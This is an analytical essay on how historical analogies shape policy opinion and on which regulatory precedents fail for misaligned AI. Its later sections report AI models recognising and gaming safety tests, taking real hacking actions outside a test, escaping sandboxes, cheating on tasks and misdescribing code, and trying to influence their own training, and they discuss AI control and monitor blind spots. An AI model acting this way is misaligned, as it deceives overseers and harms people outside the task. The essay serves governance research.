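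The name of a room is not a good reason to go to war, so this is a clear case of surface similarity affecting advice. But the sample was tiny, and the students knew nothing about the crisis beyond the story. Gilovich got a similar result when he asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. They gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. Expertise may not protect people from this mistake, though these samples were even smaller.

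In the first two experiments of *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022), participants read one of two lessons about the Second World War: that the harsh Treaty of Versailles had helped cause it, or that the appeasement of Hitler at Munich had. They then read an invented newspaper article in which the United States had been either tough or conciliatory in nuclear talks with Iran, and estimated how Iran would behave over the next five years.

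The first experiment by Ghilani and colleagues had 132 participants, mostly Belgian students. Those who had read about Versailles expected conciliation to turn out better than toughness, by about 20 points on a scale from −100 to 100, while those who had read about Munich expected it to turn out slightly worse. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 392 British adults, both groups expected conciliation to do better by six or seven points. Across four experiments, the average effect of the precedent was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but it was about a quarter of a standard deviation among people who knew relatively little about the current situation. If that pattern also applies to officials, precedents will most influence those who are new to AI.

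### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) reported much larger effects from metaphors. They gave 485 students a report on rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime statistics. Among students who read about a beast, 74% mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences. Among those who read about a virus, 56% did, and the rest preferred social reforms such as better schools. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them.

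In a second experiment, with 253 people online, changing the single word "beast" to "virus" reduced support for enforcement from 71% to 54%. The word had no effect when people only thought of a synonym for it before reading a report without the metaphor. The metaphor's position also seemed to matter. When it opened the report, 40% of the "beast" readers and 22% of the "virus" readers wanted to find out more about police or prisons. When it came in the last sentence, 31% and 36% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by changing how people interpret what they read next. Khong gives a similar explanation for why officials who thought of Korea were so hard to persuade with evidence about the French.

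Other researchers could not reproduce the effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". The original report also contained other metaphors, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", so they wrote a version without them. They found no effect of the metaphor in three experiments with about 250 people each. They calculated that these experiments had less than a one in three chance of detecting a small effect, so they ran a fourth with 1,026 people. In the fourth, 53% of "beast" readers put an enforcement measure first, compared with 55% of "virus" readers and 56% of "problem" readers. Reading about crime at all did seem to matter, since in the two experiments that asked for opinions beforehand, people moved towards enforcement whichever version they read.

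The disagreement was partly about how to classify neighbourhood watch schemes, one of the five policies on the list. Both teams had counted them as enforcement. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked a new group of Americans, and most saw the schemes as closer to social reform (*Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, 2015). When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified the schemes, they found a metaphor effect in the data from Steen's fourth experiment.

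Reclassifying an answer after a null result would be weak evidence on its own, because researchers can usually find a way to sort the data that supports their case. However, Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran two new experiments with more than 500 people each. One offered only a choice between police patrols and education, with no ambiguous option, and they found the effect again. They described their earlier effects as small, with Cohen's *w* of 0.15 to 0.17. When opinion is evenly divided, that is a gap of about 15 to 17 percentage points, which would matter a good deal in an election.

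*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, a meta-analysis by Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), supports the view that metaphors have some influence on political opinions. The effects were larger when the metaphor was a developed idea rather than a single word. This suggests that a detailed comparison between AI and the nuclear arms race would influence opinion more than a passing use of the word "race". But a metaphor such as a beast, unlike a historical precedent, has no policy record, so these experiments cannot show how people respond to a claim about what worked in the past.

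### Presidents who cite history

Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, tested the kind of precedents that presidents cite. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran three survey experiments on 4,444 Americans (1,166, 1,809 and 1,469 people). Each person read about a crisis in 2030 and what the president had decided to do about it. In some versions, the president also justified the decision with a precedent.

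| Crisis | President's decision | Precedent | Effect on confidence in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | Strong military response | Munich | Increase |
| China builds a military base in Panama | Naval blockade | Cuban missile crisis | Increase |
| Mass killing of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar | Military intervention | Bosnian War | Increase |
| Nuclear crisis with Iran | Limited strike instead of regime change | Vietnam War or Philippine–American War | No clear effect |

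Citing a precedent raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The effect was broadly similar for Democrats and Republicans, and for hawks and doves. People who read a precedent were also more likely to expect the policy to succeed (by 7.8 points) and to think its benefits outweighed its costs (by 5.8 points). The biggest gain, 14.2 points, was in their opinion of the president's qualities, such as competence and knowledge of history.

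Blair and colleagues think the Vietnam and Philippine precedents failed because they counted against regime change without supporting the limited strike the president had chosen. Precedents for AI can have the same weakness. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to doubt one kind of treaty, but it does not help anyone win support for a licensing agency.

The third experiment again concerned Taiwan, but compared different justifications. The president said that China was expansionist and that letting it take Taiwan would encourage further conquests, and attributed this view to the lesson of Munich, a gut feeling, or experts at the Defense and State Departments. Munich persuaded more people than the gut feeling did (p = 0.034), but there was no detectable difference between Munich and the experts (p = 0.413). *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), the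 version published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, adds that these other justifications change opinions in much the same ways as analogies. In the comparison that produced the 7.4 points, the president without a precedent gave no reason, so much of the gain may come from giving a reason, historical or not.

The president's decision was also the same with and without the precedent. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that precedents help justify a decision to the public, but little evidence on whether a precedent would change what someone decides.

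Blair and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier studies had found weak effects or none. Lucy Barnes and Timothy Hicks (2022) studied the comparison between a government's budget and a household's, which British politicians often used to argue for spending cuts. They found no evidence that it made people favour cuts. Instead, people who already favoured cuts endorsed it. Jack Blumenau and Benjamin Lauderdale (2024) tested many kinds of argument on a range of British policy questions. Some kinds were modestly more persuasive than others, and appeals to authority were among the most persuasive, but the persuasiveness of arguments of the same kind varied widely between issues. A study in Chile found that comparing police brutality with repression under the dictator Augusto Pinochet increased support for police reform only among people already inclined towards it.

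These results can be reconciled. British voters had heard the household comparison for years and had opinions about public spending, whereas few Americans have a settled view on how to respond to a Chinese base in Panama. Barnes and Hicks also measured what people wanted the government to do, which is probably harder to change than confidence in a decision already made. Few people have a settled view on how to inspect a data centre, so AI may be more like the foreign crises than public spending, at least until parties take firm positions on it.

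### Whether the same is true of officials

The best statistical study of precedents among politicians suggests that they mostly justify decisions rather than change them. In January 1991 the US Congress debated whether to authorise war against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait. Supporters of war cited Munich and opponents cited Vietnam. Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, examined whether these analogies affected members' decisions and concluded that members mostly used them to justify choices that depended on ideology and party.

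This is fairly convincing about the 1991 debate but less so about how members formed their general views. Vietnam might have turned a senator into a dove who then voted against the Gulf War. An analysis that accounts for ideology would attribute that vote to ideology, even though the precedent had helped to form it. Analogies are also more likely to be mere rhetoric in congressional speeches than in the confidential memoranda that Khong studied, and officials working on chip inspection usually have no party line to follow.

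Nearly all the experiments used students or members of the public, so it matters whether officials respond the same way. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer (2022) combined 162 pairs of results from studies that ran the same experiment on political elites and on the public, and found that the two groups responded more similarly than political scientists tend to assume. Blair and colleagues cite this as a reason to expect their own results to hold for elites, though they have not tested it.

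Kertzer's finding makes it harder to dismiss experiments on the public as irrelevant to government. But it concerns political experiments in general, and precedents might be an exception. Officials usually know more about the current problem, and Ghilani's results suggest that this knowledge would weaken a precedent's effect. They also discuss decisions for weeks with colleagues who may favour a different precedent, as Ball and Bundy did. On the other hand, an official who has spent twenty years in arms control or public health could be influenced far more by a precedent from that field than a survey respondent is by a paragraph describing one.

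### Experiments and polls about AI

Experiments that vary how AI is described have found small effects. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", and the rest read both statements or neither. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.59 among people who read only the hopeful statement and 2.41 among those who read only the frightening one. Neither average differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read neither statement.

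The gap was widest when pictures matched the words, but it was still only about half a point. Support was 2.70 when the hopeful statement came with pictures of Alexa and Siri, and 2.22 when the frightening one came with pictures of killer robots from films. However, a single sentence is a weak treatment, and people in 2020 had much less experience of AI than they do now. The questions were about whether to develop, fund or ban AI, so the answers could not show whether a description makes people prefer one kind of regulation to another.

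The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, has done more extensive work on metaphors for AI. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes survey experiments on 7,867 American adults. The metaphors it developed include AI as a credit score, a rigged game and an amplifier of society's prejudices. The Institute published this account in May 2026 but ran the surveys between July 2022 and March 2023, when ChatGPT was new or did not yet exist. All the messages were about bias in AI, so the results are useful to campaigners against discriminatory software but provide no evidence on how people respond to comparisons with nuclear weapons or pandemics.

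In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for their own metaphors instead. They collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups, such as AI as a tool, a brain, a god or a thief. The metaphors and the attitudes they implied accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. For example, people who called it a thief trusted it less. But someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief, so the survey cannot show that metaphors cause distrust.

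*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* comes closest to testing the "arms race" comparison. It is part of a 2019 Center for the Governance of AI survey report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. All participants in the experiment read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles. One urged the United States to stay ahead, and the other two, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking, warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war.

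Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, a 27% reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. Since both warnings mentioned catastrophic war, the difference may have come from the speaker or from Hawking's appeal to common humanity. The experiment also cannot measure the effect of the words "arms race", because every participant read them. A proper test would describe the same investments to another group as "competition" or "research".

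In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, people's support for more military AI was almost unrelated to their support for cooperating with China, even though the questions mentioned the possible drawbacks of each policy. Many respondents saw no conflict between the two. An experiment that only asks whether people support each policy could therefore miss an effect of precedent on which one they would put first.

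Two surveys about American leadership in AI used different questions, scales and samples, so comparing them cannot show how the word "race" affects people's answers. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* used a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), and reported that the answers broadly matched the White House's talk of a race for dominance. The public may have adopted the White House's view, or the White House may have chosen language that suited what people already thought.

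Evidence about officials comes mostly from journalists. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that after ChatGPT's release, people in the Biden administration began to worry that human-level AI was close and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. According to Transformer, the idea of a race then led them to focus on slowing China by restricting its chip supply.

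This may well explain why the administration kept tightening the restrictions, but it cannot explain why they began. The government announced its first broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022, several weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Officials were already worried about Chinese weapons and surveillance. The race to superintelligence later gave them another reason for the policy, roughly as Taylor and Rourke would have predicted.

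### The experiment that nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have tested how rival precedents affect the officials who design institutions for AI. None seems to have compared the nuclear, pandemic, aviation and electricity precedents with one another, or measured whether any effect lasts longer than the survey. Claims that the nuclear analogy has distorted AI policy, or that a better one would improve it, therefore depend on case studies and on experiments about other subjects.

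A useful study could go like this:

1. Several weeks beforehand, researchers ask officials which AI policies they favour and what fields they have worked in.
2. Every official reads the same account of an AI company that finds its newest model has hidden some of its abilities during tests.
3. The researchers assign each official at random to one of six groups. Four groups read a briefing based on nuclear weapons, pandemics, aircraft or electricity. A fifth reads arguments for the same policies without any history, and the sixth reads no briefing.
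4. The officials write their recommendations in their own words, and then divide a fixed budget between international inspection, containment in laboratories, licensing and resilience.

The early questions would separate people who change their minds from those who already agreed with their briefing. The officials would write freely before seeing the four policies because Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that listing the options can change what people prefer. The fixed budget would force the officials to make a choice that respondents in Zhang and Dafoe's survey could avoid.

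The most informative comparison would be between the historical briefings and the arguments without history. If the nuclear briefing and the plain argument for inspection shifted equal amounts of money towards inspection, the argument would explain the shift. If the nuclear briefing made officials spend more on inspection even when its text gave no reason to think inspection suited AI, that would be evidence of the mistake Khong describes.

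Researchers could test justification separately by assigning officials a policy to defend and letting them choose the precedent. If those defending licensing mostly cited aircraft and those defending resilience mostly cited the internet, regardless of their earlier survey answers, that would show how easily people find a precedent for an assigned policy. Both experiments could find the effect they test for, since a precedent can shape one official's opinion and another official can later use it as an excuse.

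The main obstacle is the number of officials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups when opinion is about evenly split, each group needs roughly this many people:

*n* ≈ 3.9 / *d*²

Detecting an effect of 7.4 percentage points, as in Blair's experiments, would take more than 700 people per group, or over 4,000 officials for six groups. Few governments have nearly that many people working on AI institutions. With 60 officials in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more. Researchers could get more from a small sample by giving each official several scenarios, or they could include legislative staff and military officers. Such people can be recruited. For *Challenges to Creative Thinking*, researchers gave serving American officers at a military college, from majors to one-star generals, a military crisis scenario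 with limited information.

Even a large study of this kind would miss precedents that officials have absorbed over a career. Researchers could look for those by comparing the recommendations of people who came to AI from arms control, public health and aviation. But someone who already believed in treaties may have gone into arms control for that reason. Researchers would learn more by following civil servants whose departments moved them to AI work without asking what they thought about it.

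## Differences that matter when the danger is a misaligned system

Officials who come to AI from arms control, aviation or public health bring methods developed for dangers that have no aims. Uranium gives off the same radiation, and a wing has the same cracks, whether or not an inspector is present. A misaligned AI system, however, might behave better while someone is watching if that helped it reach its goal.

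Lists of differences between AI and its precedents can run to dozens. One way to rank the differences is to ask which institution each would stop from working if it were real, and whether governments could repair that institution. By that test, five matter most for misaligned AI.

| Difference | What stops working | What might repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The system can respond to oversight | Approval based on tests | Evidence from real use and from inside the model |
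| Nobody may control the system | Deterrence and treaty enforcement, once control is lost | Very little, so rules have to restrain developers earlier |
| Harm can come before release | Approval before sale | Review before training and internal use |
| The danger has no agreed measure | Fixed legal limits | Case-by-case judgement by someone independent |
| AI also monitors AI | Independent checking | Different models and human audits |

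A misaligned system's ability to respond to oversight ranks first among these differences because licences, treaty limits and recalls all depend on somebody finding out what a system will do. Loss of control ranks second because no reform would restore deterrence afterwards, whereas a legislature could move an approval requirement to an earlier stage. The order of the other three differences is more debatable.

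### Systems that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that someone is testing it. A model may put this recognition into words, or researchers may find signs of it only in the model's internal activity (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Awareness is a problem only if it changes the model's behaviour. A motorist who drives the same way with an examiner in the car still gives the examiner accurate information.

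Regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved differently in tests, though it had no goals of its own. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States whose software recognised the standard laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, and European regulators now test cars on the road as well. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the software deliberately, so investigators could find the code and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. An AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and discovering this only after deployment would be much riskier than it was with cars.

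Late in 2026, testers found frequent signs that AI models suspected they were being tested. In one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. Anthropic used a narrower measure, the share of audit transcripts in which signs inside the model linked awareness of a test to a particular choice. cheema reports that this share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In June, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also tell when they were being evaluated.

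A little algebra shows what a regulator would need to know. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *b* of the tasks it takes to be real, and never in tasks it takes to be tests. It suspects a test in a fraction *r* of the actual tests and a fraction *s* of real tasks. Testers then see a failure rate of (1 − *r*)*b*, while users get (1 − *s*)*b*, so the tests understate the problem by a factor of:

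(1 − *s*) / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 96% and the model never suspects a test in real use, the true failure rate is 25 times what the testers saw. If the model is as suspicious in real use as in tests, the tests are accurate. The 96% figure alone is therefore not enough to judge the tests' accuracy. We would also need to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use and how suspicion affects its behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of that effect.

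One outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher gave Fable 5.2, the version of the same model with stricter safeguards, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

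Safety tests can also make models look more dangerous than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

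This is the best available reply to people who assume that models fake their behavior during tests. But it is less reassuring for a regulator, because it means that a model's score depends partly on whether it correctly infers what the examiner wants. It may also explain the shortcut experiment, where the added line revealed what the test measured. An official who approved a model based on its score would need to know how the model had interpreted the test.

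A model can also mistake reality for a test. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation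 as a simulation. Otherwise, a company could explain away almost any failed test by saying the model thought the situation was simulated.

If testing before release is less reliable, regulators have to rely more on oversight after release. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models beforehand, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Monitoring usually means reading a model's actions and its written reasoning, and both are becoming less informative. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties monitors rely on are weakening faster than AISI expected.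 AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

### When nobody controls the system

Deterrence needs somebody who can decide not to act, and a treaty needs somebody who can keep a promise. For nuclear weapons that is a government. For a misaligned AI system it depends on how far things have gone:

1. Before training, a company decides whether to build the system and a government decides whether to allow it. Threats, treaties, licences and lawsuits can influence both.
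2. When the system exists and the company can still switch it off, the same pressures work, provided the company knows that something is wrong. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. No threat can make a company fix a problem it hasn't noticed.
3. When the system is acting against the company's wishes on the company's own computers, the company already wants to stop it. A foreign threat adds little and may tempt the company to hide the problem. Technical help would be more useful.
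4. When the system is running on computers that its developer cannot reach, the developer cannot comply with any demand. Retaliating against its country would punish people who have no power to end the danger.

States can therefore still restrain developers, but only if they act early. A government could also bomb or disconnect a data centre at any stage, though in the last stages it would be trying to stop the system rather than deter anyone.

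Nuclear history has a closer precedent than deterrence for the later stages. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, and to make every effort to render harmless any weapon of their own that was involved. Neither side had to trust the other's intentions, because neither wanted a war that nobody had ordered. Governments could make a similar promise about AI systems that escape control, although an AI system, unlike a warhead, could have copies in many places.

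Sceptics reply that nobody has seen such a situation. AI systems need chips and electricity, which belong to someone. Even the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in their developer's own evaluation. At the start of that year, CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarised an AISI report that had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. These are good reasons to think that escape is hard at present, but they do not show that threats would deter a system once control had been lost. They also support putting most of the effort into the stages where an owner can still act.

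### Danger before release

Approval at the point of sale would miss any harm an AI system did while its developer was training, testing or using it. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was more likely to come from its own internal use than from customers' use. That makes sense, because a model that helps to run an AI laboratory may work on training code, security systems and its own successors, and few customers could give it similar work. Anthropic reviews models before using them internally. This resembles pre-sale approval at an earlier stage, except that the company conducts the review itself.

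The time between a model's first use and its release is already long enough to matter. METR (2026) recorded observations about Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the public launch. METR thought the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

AI can upset the timing of an approval system even if it automates only part of research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites METR's estimate that AI research at Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would, and perhaps as much as three times. At 1.9 times, a developer could make 57 days' worth of progress at the old pace during a 30-day government review. If the company could use the model internally throughout the review, a longer review would widen the gap between the models the regulator had examined and those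 doing the research.

In late November, Axios reported that some anonymous employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed keeping unreleased frontier models inside the companies, or even pausing training (郑, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic 内部出现分歧*). Under a law based on medicines regulation, a model that never goes on sale needs no approval, so keeping it in-house would end the regulator's involvement. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI itself also doubted in September that the industry could go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed" for much longer (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*).

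An AI model may try to influence its own training, a hazard that drug manufacturing doesn't have. OpenAI found that one of its internal models, while in training, sometimes considered how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. The model avoided some behaviour that training could reinforce, and in some cases asked the company to exclude its outputs from training. Most of these examples sound conscientious, but a model with an unintended goal could use the same reasoning to protect that goal, and a regulator who saw only the finished product would have no record of it.

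Testing can be dangerous too. After the hacking exercise, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering its test design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Virology has the same problem, since testing how dangerous a microbe is requires the same precautions as any other work with it. The precedents that still fit despite this difference are those that apply before there is a product: reactor licences, laboratory containment and the DNA pause of the 1970s.

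People who think the danger before release is exaggerated point out that a company's staff are few, expert and able to shut the system down, and that the company would be the first to be harmed by an accident. They can also cite METR's doubts about full automation and Anthropic's conclusion that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. Inspectors inside a laboratory would have to see commercial secrets. These are reasons to keep early reviews narrow, perhaps limited to models that do AI research or have access to security systems. They are weaker reasons for having no outside review, because the company itself made the assessment that the expected harm was low.

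### No agreed measure of the danger

A nuclear chain reaction grows if each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other to split, just as an epidemic grows if each infected person infects, on average, more than one other. The critical mass is the amount of material needed for the reaction to sustain itself. In both cases, experts from rival countries can measure this average and get roughly the same answer.

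A number like this exists in theory for one kind of AI danger. Suppose an improvement makes AI research 10% faster, and the faster research leads to another improvement with the same chips and staff. Progress keeps accelerating if the second improvement adds more than 10%, and the effect fades if it adds less. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up does not show which is happening, because it measures how much AI is helping now, not how much further help each gain will produce. Even a reliable figure would measure only how fast AI was improving, not whether its goals were safe.

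Without such a number, companies and their critics argue about what the results mean. In a biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that this was too low to trigger Anthropic's next biology threshold, but wanted to know what number would. He disagreed with the company's decision that the model had not crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research. An amended securities filing, dated the day after the model's release, stated that Anthropic had met such a threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A foreign government could hardly verify a threshold that depends on a company's expectations, though such a threshold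 may be sensible.

Regulators often manage without a single unit of danger. Drug regulators have never had one. They weigh a medicine's harms against its benefits for each disease, and allow much worse side effects in a cancer treatment than in a headache pill. A national regulator that people trust can use its judgement in this way, but a treaty between rivals needs something that both sides can count. Negotiators would probably have to settle for computing power, with limits that soon go out of date. The missing measure is therefore a bigger problem for the nuclear precedent than for the precedents of medicines or aircraft.

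### AI that monitors AI

Using one frontier AI system to monitor another is now typical, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The volume of material makes this hard to avoid. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems during tests. AI agents first searched about 141,000 transcripts, and three incidents were found. That search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts automatically and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need more than 75 working years.

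The wider search found no further incidents as serious as the first four. A Claude model was checking the conduct of other Claude models, so readers have to decide how much to trust that result. The August *Risk Report* also contains a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from Claude. Anthropic found the missing transcripts while assembling material for METR, so preparing for an outside reader helped where the AI search had failed.

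A monitor can be much less reliable when it shares flaws with the model it watches. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of bad actions by unrelated models, but shares a blind spot with the model it watches that hides 10% of that model's bad actions. It will miss all of those and 1% of the rest, for a total of 10.9%. Tests on unrelated models would not reveal the higher rate.

Human institutions have made similar mistakes. In 1987 the FBI assigned Robert Hanssen to study how the Soviet Union had penetrated the bureau. Hanssen was himself a Soviet spy and gave the study to the KGB.

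One remedy is to use a monitor that is too weak to be a serious threat. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested arrangements in which an older model rates the work of a newer, less trustworthy one and people check the most suspicious pieces. But the older model's weakness also limits what it can understand, so the method becomes harder to apply as the gap between the two models grows.

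Many researchers would regard the ability to use AI to check AI as good news. Nuclear inspectors never had an assistant that could read nine million documents, and people already rely on accountants to audit accountants and on police to investigate police. This view seems broadly right, because using AI reduces the check's independence without eliminating it, and human auditors can sample the results. This difference belongs at the bottom of the ranking for now, though it would move up if AI took over the auditing as well.

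### Whether these are ordinary engineering faults

A more general objection is that all five differences rest on treating ordinary bugs as signs of an adversary. The four incidents in Anthropic's search all took place in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. On this view, forgetting to disconnect a test system is an engineering problem, regardless of what the software does afterward.

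Engineers also seem to be making progress. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that, in controlled tests, Mythos 5.2 left its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where it was supposed to work, less often than earlier models. When the sandbox was deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Help Net Security, 2026). If better training fixes the fault, one would hope to see a fall this large within months.

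One would also see this if newer models had become better at recognising tests. AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The shortcut experiment partly supports both. Fable 5.2 cheated on only about 10% of attempts across a whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But in some of the remaining cases it misdescribed its own code, and on a more ordinary programming task it still exploited flaws in the scoring.

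The two explanations lead to different predictions about real use. If training has removed the fault, misbehaviour should fall by about as much in company logs as it has in tests. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use, and outside researchers could do the same if companies gave them the data.

For choosing institutions, though, the argument over bugs and goals matters less than whether a failure shows up when someone looks for it. Volkswagen's software had no goals, and it still defeated approval testing for six years. The safety-industry precedents apply with few changes to failures that show up, but regulators can't rely on tests for failures that stay hidden, whether or not they are bugs.

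### Precedents that include a purposeful adversary

Some older institutions are designed for dangers that have their own aims. In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat advanced AI models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026). He said an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

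Security services learned long ago not to depend on testing people's loyalty. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold the names of American agents to the Soviet Union, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying. Rules that apply to everyone, loyal or not, offer better protection. Staff get access only to what their job requires, systems log what they do, and nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. Such rules are the most useful lesson AI developers could take from these precedents, because they would still work if a model had passed its tests dishonestly.

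The insider comparison also has limits. The two-person rule would need two different models, since copies of one are likely to share its faults. A bank can look into an employee's debts and past jobs, but a new model has neither. In other ways a model is easier to deal with. Its developer can test it with the same temptation thousands of times, examine its internal activity and retrain it, none of which a security service can do to a suspected spy.

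Economists study a milder conflict, the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. Suppose an agent gains *G* by cheating undetected and loses *L* if caught, and the chance of getting caught is *q*. Cheating does not pay if *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*G*, which means that:

*q* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

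A little more than a 10% chance of getting caught is enough to deter an accountant who would lose a career worth nine times the bribe. It is unclear what an AI system would have to lose. If its developer is going to replace it within months anyway, it may have almost nothing to lose, and the developer would have to catch almost every violation to deter it. The usual tools of employers and courts, such as pay, dismissal, fines and prison, may therefore do little to deter an AI system, although they still work on the company that owns it.

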